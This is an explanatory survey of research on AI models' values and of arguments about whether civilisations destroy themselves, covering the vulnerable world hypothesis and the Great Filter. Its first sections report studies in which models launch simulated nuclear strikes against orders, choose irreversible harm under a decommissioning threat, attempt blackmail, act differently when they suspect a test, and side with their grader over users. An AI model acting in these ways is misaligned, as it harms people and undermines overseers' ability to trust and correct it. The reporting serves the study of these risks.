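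Other researchers doubt that answers like these reflect stable preferences. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, cite studies in which models' answers to opinion surveys changed with the wording and became closer to random when the options were shuffled. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent. They also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed very similar across seven languages, and when they added typing errors, changed the labels for the options, or asked the questions in the middle of programming tasks.

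That is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable. It is weaker evidence that any particular exchange rate is stable, because a model could rank a fall in poverty above a kayak in every language and still value American lives relative to Japanese lives differently from one language to another.

### Animals, ecosystems and people

*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with the German public, using 17 questions from a national survey of environmental attitudes, such as whether they are troubled by the thought of the conditions people are leaving to future generations. Nineteen models scored above the average of the 2,552 people surveyed in 2024 on both feelings and beliefs about the environment, and four scored below it on both. But most models put the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at between 50 and 200 euros, below the German Environment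 Agency's estimate of 300 euros for the damage it does.

These attitudes were easy to shift. The models' answers changed when Kunkel and colleagues told them to play a role, such as a company's finance chief. When users described themselves, the answers also moved towards those users' views. A model may therefore express more concern for a forest to an environmentalist than to someone who wants to cut it down.

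When animals' interests conflict with people's, models usually favour people. Jotautaitė and colleagues showed 17 models 1,003 statements that treated animals as less important because of their species, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models recognised 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34 per cent morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur most often and for meat least often.

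In another test, seven models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save. They nearly always saved one human over 100 dogs or pigs, and favoured humans more strongly than American adults or children did in earlier studies. But in a second scenario, a human and a chimpanzee were dying of the same disease and there was medicine for only one. The models showed no preference when the two had equal mental abilities, and five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee when it was more capable. Human participants favoured the human in every version.

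Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. This would not be entirely reassuring for people, since a machine that applied this rule consistently might rank a superintelligence above a human. However, the question drew attention to mental capacity, and the models might have given weight to any other trait it mentioned.

### Concern under pressure

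A model can express concern for nature in a survey without giving anything up. *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tested whether models would still protect living things when their instructions pushed them the other way. Each scenario offered one option that was good for people, the biosphere and the AI itself, and another that did irreversible harm for a short-term gain. The pressure rose over six levels, which included a threat to decommission the model and an instruction to ignore side effects.

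They tested an open model from the Qwen family and three versions of it that they had trained further. The extra training used a small collection of documents about decisions that benefit people and nature together, including 198 adapted World Bank project evaluations. This table shows how many times out of 22 each version chose irreversible harm:

| Version | No pressure | Performance target | Target is all that counts | Threat of decommissioning | "Ignore side effects" | Maximum pressure |
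|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Lightest extra training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Heaviest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The trained versions were not simply refusing to act, since all four versions went ahead in 16 other cases where doing so was right, such as dealing with crop pests. The original model did worse when given more room to reason, choosing irreversible harm in 20 of the 22 cases at maximum pressure.

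The heaviest training worked least well, although Northen and Wang had expected it to work best. That ranking is uncertain because they ran each test only once, and just changing a software library moved the original model's average rate of harmful choices from 25 to 20 per cent. The trained versions averaged between 0.4 and 9 per cent, and their difference from the original is much harder to explain as chance.

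They also tried instructing the models to use warm language about sustainability but let the business numbers decide. Even without other pressure, the original model chose irreversible harm in 20 of 22 cases, compared with two for the lightly trained version.

Among 21 publicly available models, the average rate of harmful choices ranged from zero to 93 per cent. Most of the leading models expressed concern but gave way under pressure. Two made no harmful choices. Leading Claude models were among the best performers, but Claude models also helped to write the scenarios, and Northen and Wang acknowledge that this may have given them an advantage.

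### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Other experiments bear more directly on whether a model would try to stop people from destroying themselves. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional countries that could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All the models escalated at first, and most took violent or nuclear action on rare occasions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

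In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a longer contest of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

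Players used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one player threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy a whole country. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, but a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one turned both into all-out war.

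No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

The models mostly wrote about nuclear weapons as tools. Claude wrote that limited use would show that "conventional defeat will not be accepted passively". Gemini threatened the enemy's population centres and wrote, "we either win together or perish together". GPT-5.2 described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped to restrain leaders in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Alternatively, the human taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks, and no crisis has yet put it under enough pressure to show this.

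*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduced the decision to a single move. Nine models advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In one version, the country was certain to win without launching a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent of them. When the prompt was in Japanese, Claude never launched, while GPT-5.2 did in 97 per cent of runs. Claude's reasoning in English contained words such as "civilians" or "genocide" in 13 of the 30 runs. It launched in one of those 13 runs and in 11 of the other 17.

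Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use. They collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, which used real countries instead of invented ones. About half the scenarios were crises. In these, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Nuclear threats and use together averaged 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. The researchers also asked the same crisis question five times with the options shuffled, and all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time.

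Part of the difference from Payne's results arises because Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games that long would include at least one use (1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup>). The rest of the difference may arise because rivals in Payne's games kept escalating and a player could lose.

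### Whether a game reveals a motive

A model that launches missiles in a war game may be doing what the game seems to require rather than expressing its values. The experimenters also supplied many of the motives. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing its "role as aggressor" and an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. Gemini, playing a leader whom the briefing described as unpredictable, wrote of projecting "an image of unpredictable bravado".

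Touchent told the models that their leadership expected them to win. He also presented the decision whether to launch a nuclear strike as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly. Those refusals are also evidence about the models' values, and they suggest more restraint than the launches do.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 experiments. It usually held back in Payne's games without a deadline, launched every time in Touchent's English scenarios, and almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study. A fixed attitude to nuclear war would not easily explain all three results. The experiments also do not show that the model lacks concern for real people, since a model with that concern could still destroy imaginary ones.

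These experiments are better evidence about how a model might behave as an adviser. A military system built on a language model would also receive a role, an objective and a description of the enemy, and it might not be able to tell an exercise from a real crisis. If a deadline or a change of language can alter a model's advice in a game, it might also do so in a war.

### Why good answers may not be enough

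Most tests of AI models' concern for animals and nature only examine their answers to questions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that these tests don't measure whether a model with tools acts on that concern. For example, a model might condemn bullfighting in conversation and still buy tickets to a bullfight.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one set of alignment tests. This suspicion can change how models behave. In the blackmail experiment that Chin describes, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave worse elsewhere.

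A model trained on rewards may also learn to aim at the reward itself. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often. A model with this habit might protect a wetland only because it expected a good grade, and drain it if it thought the grader preferred that.

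### What lasting concern would look like

Better evidence would come from choices in which a model must give up progress towards another goal to protect something. Suppose an AI agent runs an irrigation system and earns points for the size of the harvest. It can release water to keep a wetland alive, but its instructions don't mention wildlife. Experimenters could make the release reduce the harvest by 1 per cent, then 10, then 50, and see when the agent stopped releasing water. *HarvestBench* (2026) is a test of this general kind, designed to measure whether AI agents will accept a loss to avoid killing animals.

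The agent might still have an instrumental reason to save the wetland, for example if the wetland sheltered insects that pollinate the crops. Experimenters could remove that benefit and see whether the agent kept releasing water. They could also teach it that its grader would judge it only on the harvest. If it still gave up water to keep the wetland alive, it would be harder to argue that it was protecting the crops or seeking approval.

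Because the agent may suspect a test, experimenters could compare runs in which it thought the farm was real with runs in which it did not. They could also look for evidence inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues found they could predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, more accurately in larger models. The same concern should appear in different languages and roles, and with users who disagree about wildlife.

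A model's concern for living things should also survive further training. Northen and Wang's lightly trained model held up well against pressure and against the instruction to put business first, but they did not test it after further training. They cite earlier work in which even harmless extra training weakened models' safety behaviour. A developer might therefore remove this concern by accident while teaching the model something else.

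## Mathematical arguments that self-destruction is only a matter of time

Whether humanity needs a machine to protect it depends partly on how likely humanity is to destroy itself without one. Some writers think self-destruction is certain in the long run, whatever weapon or accident causes it. They argue that if a civilisation has some chance of destroying itself every century, it must eventually do so.

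### Constant and falling risks

Suppose a civilisation's risk of destroying itself is 10 per cent a century. Its chance of surviving one century is 0.9, two centuries 0.9 × 0.9, and ten centuries 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. Its chance of surviving a hundred is about 0.003 per cent. A smaller constant risk only delays the end. At 1 per cent a century, a civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 centuries but only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting 1,000.

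If the risk instead halves every century, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the chance of surviving forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × ..., or about 81 per cent. Nearly all the danger falls in the first few centuries.

A falling risk of self-destruction does not always give a civilisation a chance of lasting forever, because the risk can fall too slowly. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of the original 10 per cent in the third, and so on, it approaches zero, but the civilisation still has no chance of lasting forever.

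| Risk | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every century | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 10% divided by the number of the century | 74% | 59% | 0 |
| 10%, halving every century | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the general rule. If X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is:

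S = e<sup>−X</sup>

If X, the sum of all future risks, is 0.1, the chance of survival is 90 per cent. If X is 1, the chance is 37 per cent, and if X is infinite, it is zero. Survival is therefore possible only if X is finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer.

In the middle row of the table, self-destruction is certain in the end, but the civilisation still has nearly one chance in four of lasting a million centuries. Something else might also end it first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. If the natural risk were that high, and the risk of self-destruction stayed at one in a million a year, a natural disaster would end the civilisation first about 53 per cent of the time. So even a constant risk does not make *self*-destruction inevitable, unless the civilisation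 is safe from everything else.

We cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which row of the table describes a real civilisation. We also need some reason to think the risk will stay high or fall.

### Many people with the means to cause disaster

A model by the physician John Sotos offers a reason to expect a persistent risk. It assumes that advances in biotechnology will give many people the means to end their civilisation. E is the number of people who have the means, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. Each person refrains for a year with a probability of 1 − P, so the chance that all E of them refrain for *y* years is:

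C(*y*) = (1 − P)<sup>E*y*</sup>

The median survival time, at which this chance has fallen to a half, is about 0.7 / (EP). Suppose a million people have the means and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of using them in a year. The median is then 0.7 / (1,000,000 × 0.000000001), or 700 years. This civilisation probably won't last as long as the Roman Empire and its eastern successor did, even though almost everyone in it is harmless.

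Sotos estimated E from counts of authors in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and found a median lifespan of decades to centuries even with optimistic values for P. The number of civilisations halves over each median lifespan, so after 80 of them only about one civilisation in 10<sup>24</sup> would be left.

Cooper (2013) had already made a similar argument in stronger terms in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*. Cooper argues that every community that reaches its space-faring age almost immediately uses its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and then destroys itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Cooper makes no exceptions, whereas in Sotos's model a few lucky civilisations outlast any given date. But Cooper also discusses how humanity might protect itself, particularly in the short term, so the argument seems to leave room for delay.

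The 700-year median depends on E and P staying fixed. If the number of capable people doubled every 50 years, the median would fall to about 170 years. If P instead halved every 100 years, because of better policing or better defences, the risks would add up to a finite number and the civilisation would have an 87 per cent chance of never destroying itself in this way. It is hard to believe that both would stay fixed for seven centuries. A failed attempt that killed a million people, for example, would presumably change both within a few years.

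The formula also treats people as independent, like separate rolls of a die. But a single defence, such as a treatment that works against any pathogen, could stop all of them at once. Dependence can also make things worse, since people recruit and teach each other, and a war might give thousands of them a motive in the same year.

Authorship is a poor measure of E. Many people listed on biomedical papers contributed only the statistics or ran the clinic, and many skilled people never publish. If only one author in a thousand had the means, the median in the example would be 700,000 years instead of 700. P is even harder to estimate, because nobody has ever ended a civilisation this way, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Whether a pathogen could kill everyone is a separate question, and the model simply assumes that one could.

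### What happens when nobody knows the risk

If we don't know the risk and put a middling guess into the formula, survival will look far less likely than it is.

Suppose the yearly risk is constant and equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. At the higher rate, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 0.004 per cent. At the lower rate, it is about 90 per cent. The overall chance is the average of the two, about 45 per cent. But a civilisation that faced the average rate, 0.505 per cent a year, would have only a 0.6 per cent chance.

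The difference arises because the same unknown rate applies to every year. A civilisation in the safe case stays in it for all 1,000 years. If the rate were instead drawn at random each year, every civilisation would face a mix of safe and dangerous years, and the chance would be 0.6 per cent after all.

The same reasoning greatly weakens Sotos's figure of one in 10<sup>24</sup>. Suppose E is a million and P is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in a trillion. The chance of surviving 56,000 years, which is 80 times the original median, is then about 47 per cent. If P depends on facts that are the same everywhere, such as how hard pathogens are to make, either nearly all civilisations survive that long or nearly none do. If P varies from one civilisation to the next, about half of them survive. To conclude that practically every civilisation dies, we would have to be practically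 certain that P is never very small.

Uncertainty about the yearly rate reduces how confidently anyone can predict that a civilisation will destroy itself, but it does not make the civilisation safer. In the example with two yearly rates, there is still a 50 per cent chance that the civilisation is almost certainly doomed.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck. They cannot put a ball back, so if the urn contains a black ball and they keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

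Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and others would have worked it out sooner or later. Governments might then have tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, but nobody knew that in advance.

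The hypothesis has more conditions than the urn suggests. Bostrom's claim is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly today's, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

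Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

- It makes mass destruction so easy that a few ill-disposed people are enough, as with the glass and battery.
- It gives powerful actors a strong incentive to cause mass destruction, for example by making it safe to strike first in a nuclear war.
- It gives a great many people an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster. Global warming would have been like this if the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.
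- It carries a hidden danger, so that people cause the disaster by accident even though they have weighed the risks and agreed to go ahead.

The easy route is close to Sotos's model, with a large E and a small P, but the result also depends on how much damage each weapon does. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a weapon that killed billions, a single success would be enough to end civilisation, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

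"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. That is far short of extinction, and people could recover from it. Bostrom mentions a stricter version, which concerns extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential and would be harder to establish.

Bostrom leaves it open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because people might find a defence, or leave the semi-anarchic condition through much stronger policing and global government. He thinks a general defence against the easy route would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. Many people would dread that too, and a government with such powers could do great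 harm.

Scientists can sometimes predict whether an invention will be dangerous before they make it, unlike someone drawing a ball blindly from the urn. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and before testing a bomb, scientists at Los Alamos calculated that it would not. But such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the designers of a hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

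### Why competition might reward recklessness

Two of Bostrom's four routes require only that ordinary people and governments respond to incentives, without any madmen or accidents. Suppose that each of ten countries can adopt a cheap but harmful industrial process. Each country that adopts it gains 5 but does damage of 1 to every country, including itself. Adopting the process therefore leaves a country better off by 4, whatever the others do. But if all ten adopt it, each gains 5 and suffers damage of 10, so they are all worse off than if none had adopted it.

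Competition can produce the same result even if nobody calculates anything. Suppose two groups of countries start with economies of equal size. The careful group grows by 1 per cent a year, while the reckless group ignores long-run damage and grows by 2 per cent. After 300 years the reckless group has 95 per cent of the world's economy. If the damage comes in the following century, the countries whose habits caused it will by then run almost all of the world. On this argument, civilisations on other planets would tend to go the same way, because competition would have shaped them too.

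For this to happen, the damage must arrive late and fall on everyone. If pollution mostly harmed the country that produced it, and did so within a few years, careful countries would overtake reckless ones. Countries must also be unable to enforce an agreement. In the example with ten countries, a fine of more than 4 would be enough to stop them from using the process. Competition on a planet can also end if a single world government forms. That government would bear all the damage itself, so it would have a reason to avoid it, though it might still be short-sighted or incompetent.

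New technology can also weaken a dangerous incentive. Early in the Cold War, American plans favoured striking first in a crisis. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack and strike back, notably missiles on submarines, so a first strike made much less sense. Bostrom points out that if submarines had been easy to track, the fear of being struck first could have led either side to start a war that neither wanted.

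### Running out of forest

A civilisation might also use up something it cannot live without. The physicists Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, put the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophic collapse at less than 10 per cent. They used a model, first applied to Easter Island, in which N is the number of people and R is the area of forest:

dN/dt = *r*N (1 − N / βR)

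dR/dt = *r*′R (1 − R / R<sub>c</sub>) − *a*NR

In the first equation, the population grows until it reaches βR, the number of people that the forest can support. In the second, the forest grows back towards its original area, R<sub>c</sub>, while people cut it down at a rate that depends on their technology, *a*. The forest recovers about ten times more slowly than the population grows. The population therefore passes the number that the shrinking forest can support, then crashes.

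In Bologna and Aquino's model, humanity can avoid collapse only by becoming able to use the Sun's entire output before the population peaks. That output is about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, compared with the roughly 10<sup>13</sup> watts humanity uses today. They assume that energy use grows as fast as Moore's law for computer chips, doubling every two years except during random pauses, so reaching that level takes about 180 years on average. The population peaks after 130 years if β is estimated at 700, and after 22 years if it is estimated at 170, which they consider more realistic. They ran the model 10,000 times for each setting. Under 10 per cent of runs succeeded with the higher β, and none did with the lower one at this rate of growth.

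The lower estimate doesn't fit the facts. If each square kilometre of forest supports 170 people, the remaining 40 million square kilometres can support 6.8 billion, but the paper gives the current population as 7.5 billion. The simulations start in 2000, so the population should have peaked in about 2022. It has since passed 8 billion and is still growing.

The condition for escape is also extremely demanding. A society that wanted to avoid running out of trees could plant more, farm less land or use other materials long before it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. The model excludes these options because it holds the rate of clearing per person constant. Bologna and Aquino admit that this is a rough approximation, but argue that large changes within a few decades are hard to imagine without very strong collective efforts.

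Even if its assumptions are right, the model predicts a collapse rather than extinction. With either estimate of β, its two equations balance at a little under a billion people, roughly the world's population in 1800.

Bologna and Aquino extend the result to other planets, arguing that a typical civilisation has about two centuries after it industrialises to learn to spread through its own solar system. They blame "economical" societies, which put their members' interests above those of the ecosystem, and think only civilisations that change in time will survive. This repeats the competition argument, but the equations do not test it because they include neither competition nor any way for a society to change.

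### Whether the danger is temporary

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that many planets might pass through a "time of perils", in which their inhabitants discover science, quickly acquire the power to destroy themselves, and either learn to limit its use or perish. Parfit and the philosopher Toby Ord have both argued that humanity is in such a period now, and that the risk will become low if people get through it. They hope for something like the bottom row of the table at the start of this section.

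In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines how much depends on this hope. If the risk is always 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. If it is 20 per cent for two centuries and 0.1 per cent from then on, the chance of reaching the safe period is 64 per cent, and the average future is about 640 centuries. But if the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, the chance of surviving it is about one in 70,000, and the average future is again about four centuries. The perilous period therefore has to be short for humanity to expect a long future. Even a risk of 0.1 per cent a century would eventually end the civilisation, after about another 1,000 centuries on average.

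Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall like this. People who think it is high now usually blame new technology, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. The risk would therefore fall only if something soon made people much better at managing technology.

Ord suggests that humanity could mature as a person does, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that such changes would be too small. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people joined a world government, the number of people whose safety it cared about would rise by a factor of 20. For China or India, which each have over 15 per cent, the factor would be less than 7. Even if the risk fell by a factor of 20, from 20 per cent to 1 per cent a century, it would still be ten times the 0.1 per cent in the example. Thorstad also expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they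 are.

Sagan thought that surviving civilisations would have to spread into space. If three planets each had an independent 10 per cent risk of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all three in the same century would be only 0.1 per cent. But if there were also a 1 per cent risk of something that could reach every planet, spreading out would not reduce that risk, and the total would be about 1.1 per cent. Thorstad argues that the dangers that most worry people like Ord could reach every planet. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop an AI that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning, but building them would take millennia.

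Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage the risks. This would also answer the competition argument, but the agent would need a lasting reason to protect people.

### Growth as a danger and as a way out

Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner one of the best for the view that the danger is temporary. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while their lives and their future become more worth protecting. They should therefore be willing to spend a growing share of their income on safety. The risk could then follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising while a society is poor and falling once it is rich, as some kinds of pollution do.

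In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version, A is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep, giving up the rest for safety. Actual consumption is A*x*, and the hazard rate is proportional to A<sup>α</sup>*x*<sup>β</sup>, where β is greater than α. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and technology improves fourfold. If people keep *x* the same, the risk also rises fourfold. If they cut *x* from 1 to 0.4, they still consume 60 per cent more than before, and the risk falls by 36 per cent, since 4 × 0.4<sup>2</sup> is 0.64. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the best policy lowers the hazard rate so fast that its total over all time is finite, even though each new technology is dangerous on its own.

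They also argue that a society that stopped developing would still eventually destroy itself, because it would keep the hazard rate it had when it stopped, and any constant rate above zero is eventually fatal. If a disaster returned the world to the technology of 1924, people might be safer for a while, but they would then have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If risk depends only on the level of technology, and some higher level is safe, faster development reduces the time spent at each dangerous level.

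This depends on safety measures keeping up with technology. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a policy factor that falls over time as 1 / (1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup>, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the hazard rate adds up to 2 over all time and the chance of surviving forever is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>, the total is infinite and the chance is zero.

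Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model because it made consumption the source of the danger, whereas most people who expect catastrophe blame technology. In the newer version, technology itself is dangerous, which largely answers that objection. A harder objection to answer is that the model assumes a planner who chooses the best policy for everyone, and no such planner exists. Wealth makes people more willing to pay for safety, but safety benefits the whole world, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. A participant in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of being conquered can drive even rich countries to develop dangerous weapons.

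In the original version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner found that even perfect policy cannot avert an eventual catastrophe if the risk grows too fast as the economy expands and research yields less and less. The economic models therefore show what would have to be true for survival to be possible, but not that civilisations tend to survive.

The safest policy in these models also depends on where the danger comes from. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of having a technology from the risk of developing it. Nuclear arsenals are dangerous for as long as they exist, so it helps to move quickly to a world that can control them. An experiment in a virology laboratory, or the first use of an AI whose effects nobody can predict, carries a one-time risk. If that risk is the same whenever people take it, taking it sooner makes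 no difference, but they can avoid it by not going ahead at all. Their December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* still concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero, because some dangerous technology already exists and people may need new technology to control it.

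## What the absence of visible alien civilisations shows

We cannot determine from mathematical models how likely civilisations are to destroy themselves, and humanity is only one example, whose outcome is still unknown. Other civilisations would provide better evidence. If thousands have arisen in the Galaxy and none is visible, perhaps nearly all of them destroyed themselves. Astronomers have discussed this possibility since the early days of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI).

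### How self-destruction entered the Drake equation

Only about ten people attended the 1961 meeting where Drake presented the equation, according to *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2023). Other astronomers soon decided that the answer depended mainly on L, the number of years a civilisation stays detectable, because guesses for L varied enormously. Sebastian von Hoerner did so in 1961, and Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan in a 1966 book, according to *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the paper that sets out Sotos's model.

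*The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017) recounts that Drake thought the other factors in his equation multiplied to about one, so the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy (N) would equal their lifetime in years (L). He put both at 10,000. If civilisations lasted only a century, the same reasoning would give 100 of them. Neighbours would typically be thousands of light years apart, so anyone who sent a message would be dead long before a reply could arrive.

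Such short lifetimes seemed plausible during the Cold War, when some supporters of SETI based their guesses about other civilisations on politics on Earth. Von Hoerner and two other early supporters, John Billingham and Barney Oliver, thought that as many as 99 per cent of civilisations would destroy themselves long before they could contact the Earth, according to *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021). Shklovskii eventually gave up on SETI because he came to believe that civilisations soon destroy themselves.

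Even a 99 per cent rate of self-destruction would not make L short, because L is an average. Suppose 99 civilisations in 100 destroy themselves after a century, and the remaining one lasts 100 million years. The average is then about a million years, and Drake's other factors would give a million civilisations in the Galaxy today, nearly all of them very old. Self-destruction would have to be far more reliable than that to explain the silence.

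### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked which part of the path from lifeless matter to a civilisation spread across space is difficult. He listed nine steps: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and expansion into space. Nothing visible from the Earth seems to have completed all nine, so at least one must be much harder than it looks. The Great Filter is the step or steps that keep nearly all lifeless planets from ever producing a civilisation visible across space.

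The filter's position matters a great deal to humanity. Suppose that only one suitable planet in a trillion completes the path. If only one in a trillion reaches humanity's stage, then humanity is already past the filter and the silence is no cause for alarm. But if one in a thousand reaches this stage, only one in a billion of those civilisations completes the path.

Hanson therefore thinks finding extraterrestrial life would probably be bad news. If astronomers found cells on Mars that had arisen independently of life on Earth, they would have reason to think the early steps are easy. More of the filter would then probably lie ahead.

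A filter ahead could be something other than self-destruction. Hanson's last step is expansion, so a peaceful civilisation that stayed on its own planet for a billion years would never reach it. Dougan (2026) suggests in *The Great Filter hypothesis* that falling birth rates could be the filter. Hanson doubts that a lack of interest in space would be enough, because a few enthusiasts could settle other stars while everyone else stayed at home.

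Hanson also looked for signs that the hard steps are in the past. Imagine that someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and that the locks would normally take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. Nearly every attempt fails, but when all five locks open in time, the last three take about 12, 14 and 14 minutes on average. Hard steps therefore take similar lengths of time on planets where they all succeed, however hard each one is.

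The Earth's fossil record has about five major changes at very roughly equal intervals, which fits the idea that life here got through several hard steps. But some of the changes coincided with events such as the rise of oxygen, which may have set their timing. The lock calculation also shows that the record can't be used to measure the filter, because a step that normally takes 10 billion years would leave the same gap as one that normally takes 10 trillion.

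### A limit on lifetimes

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, turn the silence into a number. They use a simplified Drake equation:

N = P × f × L / T

P is the number of habitable planets in the Galaxy, f is the fraction of them that ever produce a technological civilisation, and T is the number of years such a planet can support life. L / T is therefore the share of that time during which the planet's civilisation exists.

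They take P as a million and T as 5 billion years. In their most optimistic case, f is 1, meaning every habitable planet produces a civilisation, and N is L divided by 5,000. If there is at most one civilisation at a time, and humanity is that one, L can be at most about 5,000 years.

If only one habitable planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, the same formula allows an L of 5 million years. The number of habitable planets matters just as much, and Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million plausible. The longest L that fits the silence is:

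| Habitable planets | All produce a civilisation | One in a thousand does | One in a million does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50,000 years | 50 million years | No limit |
| 1 million | 5,000 years | 5 million years | 5 billion years |
| 10 million | 500 years | 500,000 years | 500 million years |

"No limit" means that a civilisation could last as long as its planet is habitable. The absence of visible civilisations limits the product of P, f and L, but cannot show which of them is small. Rahvar and Rouhani call their 5,000-year figure a constraint, not a prediction.

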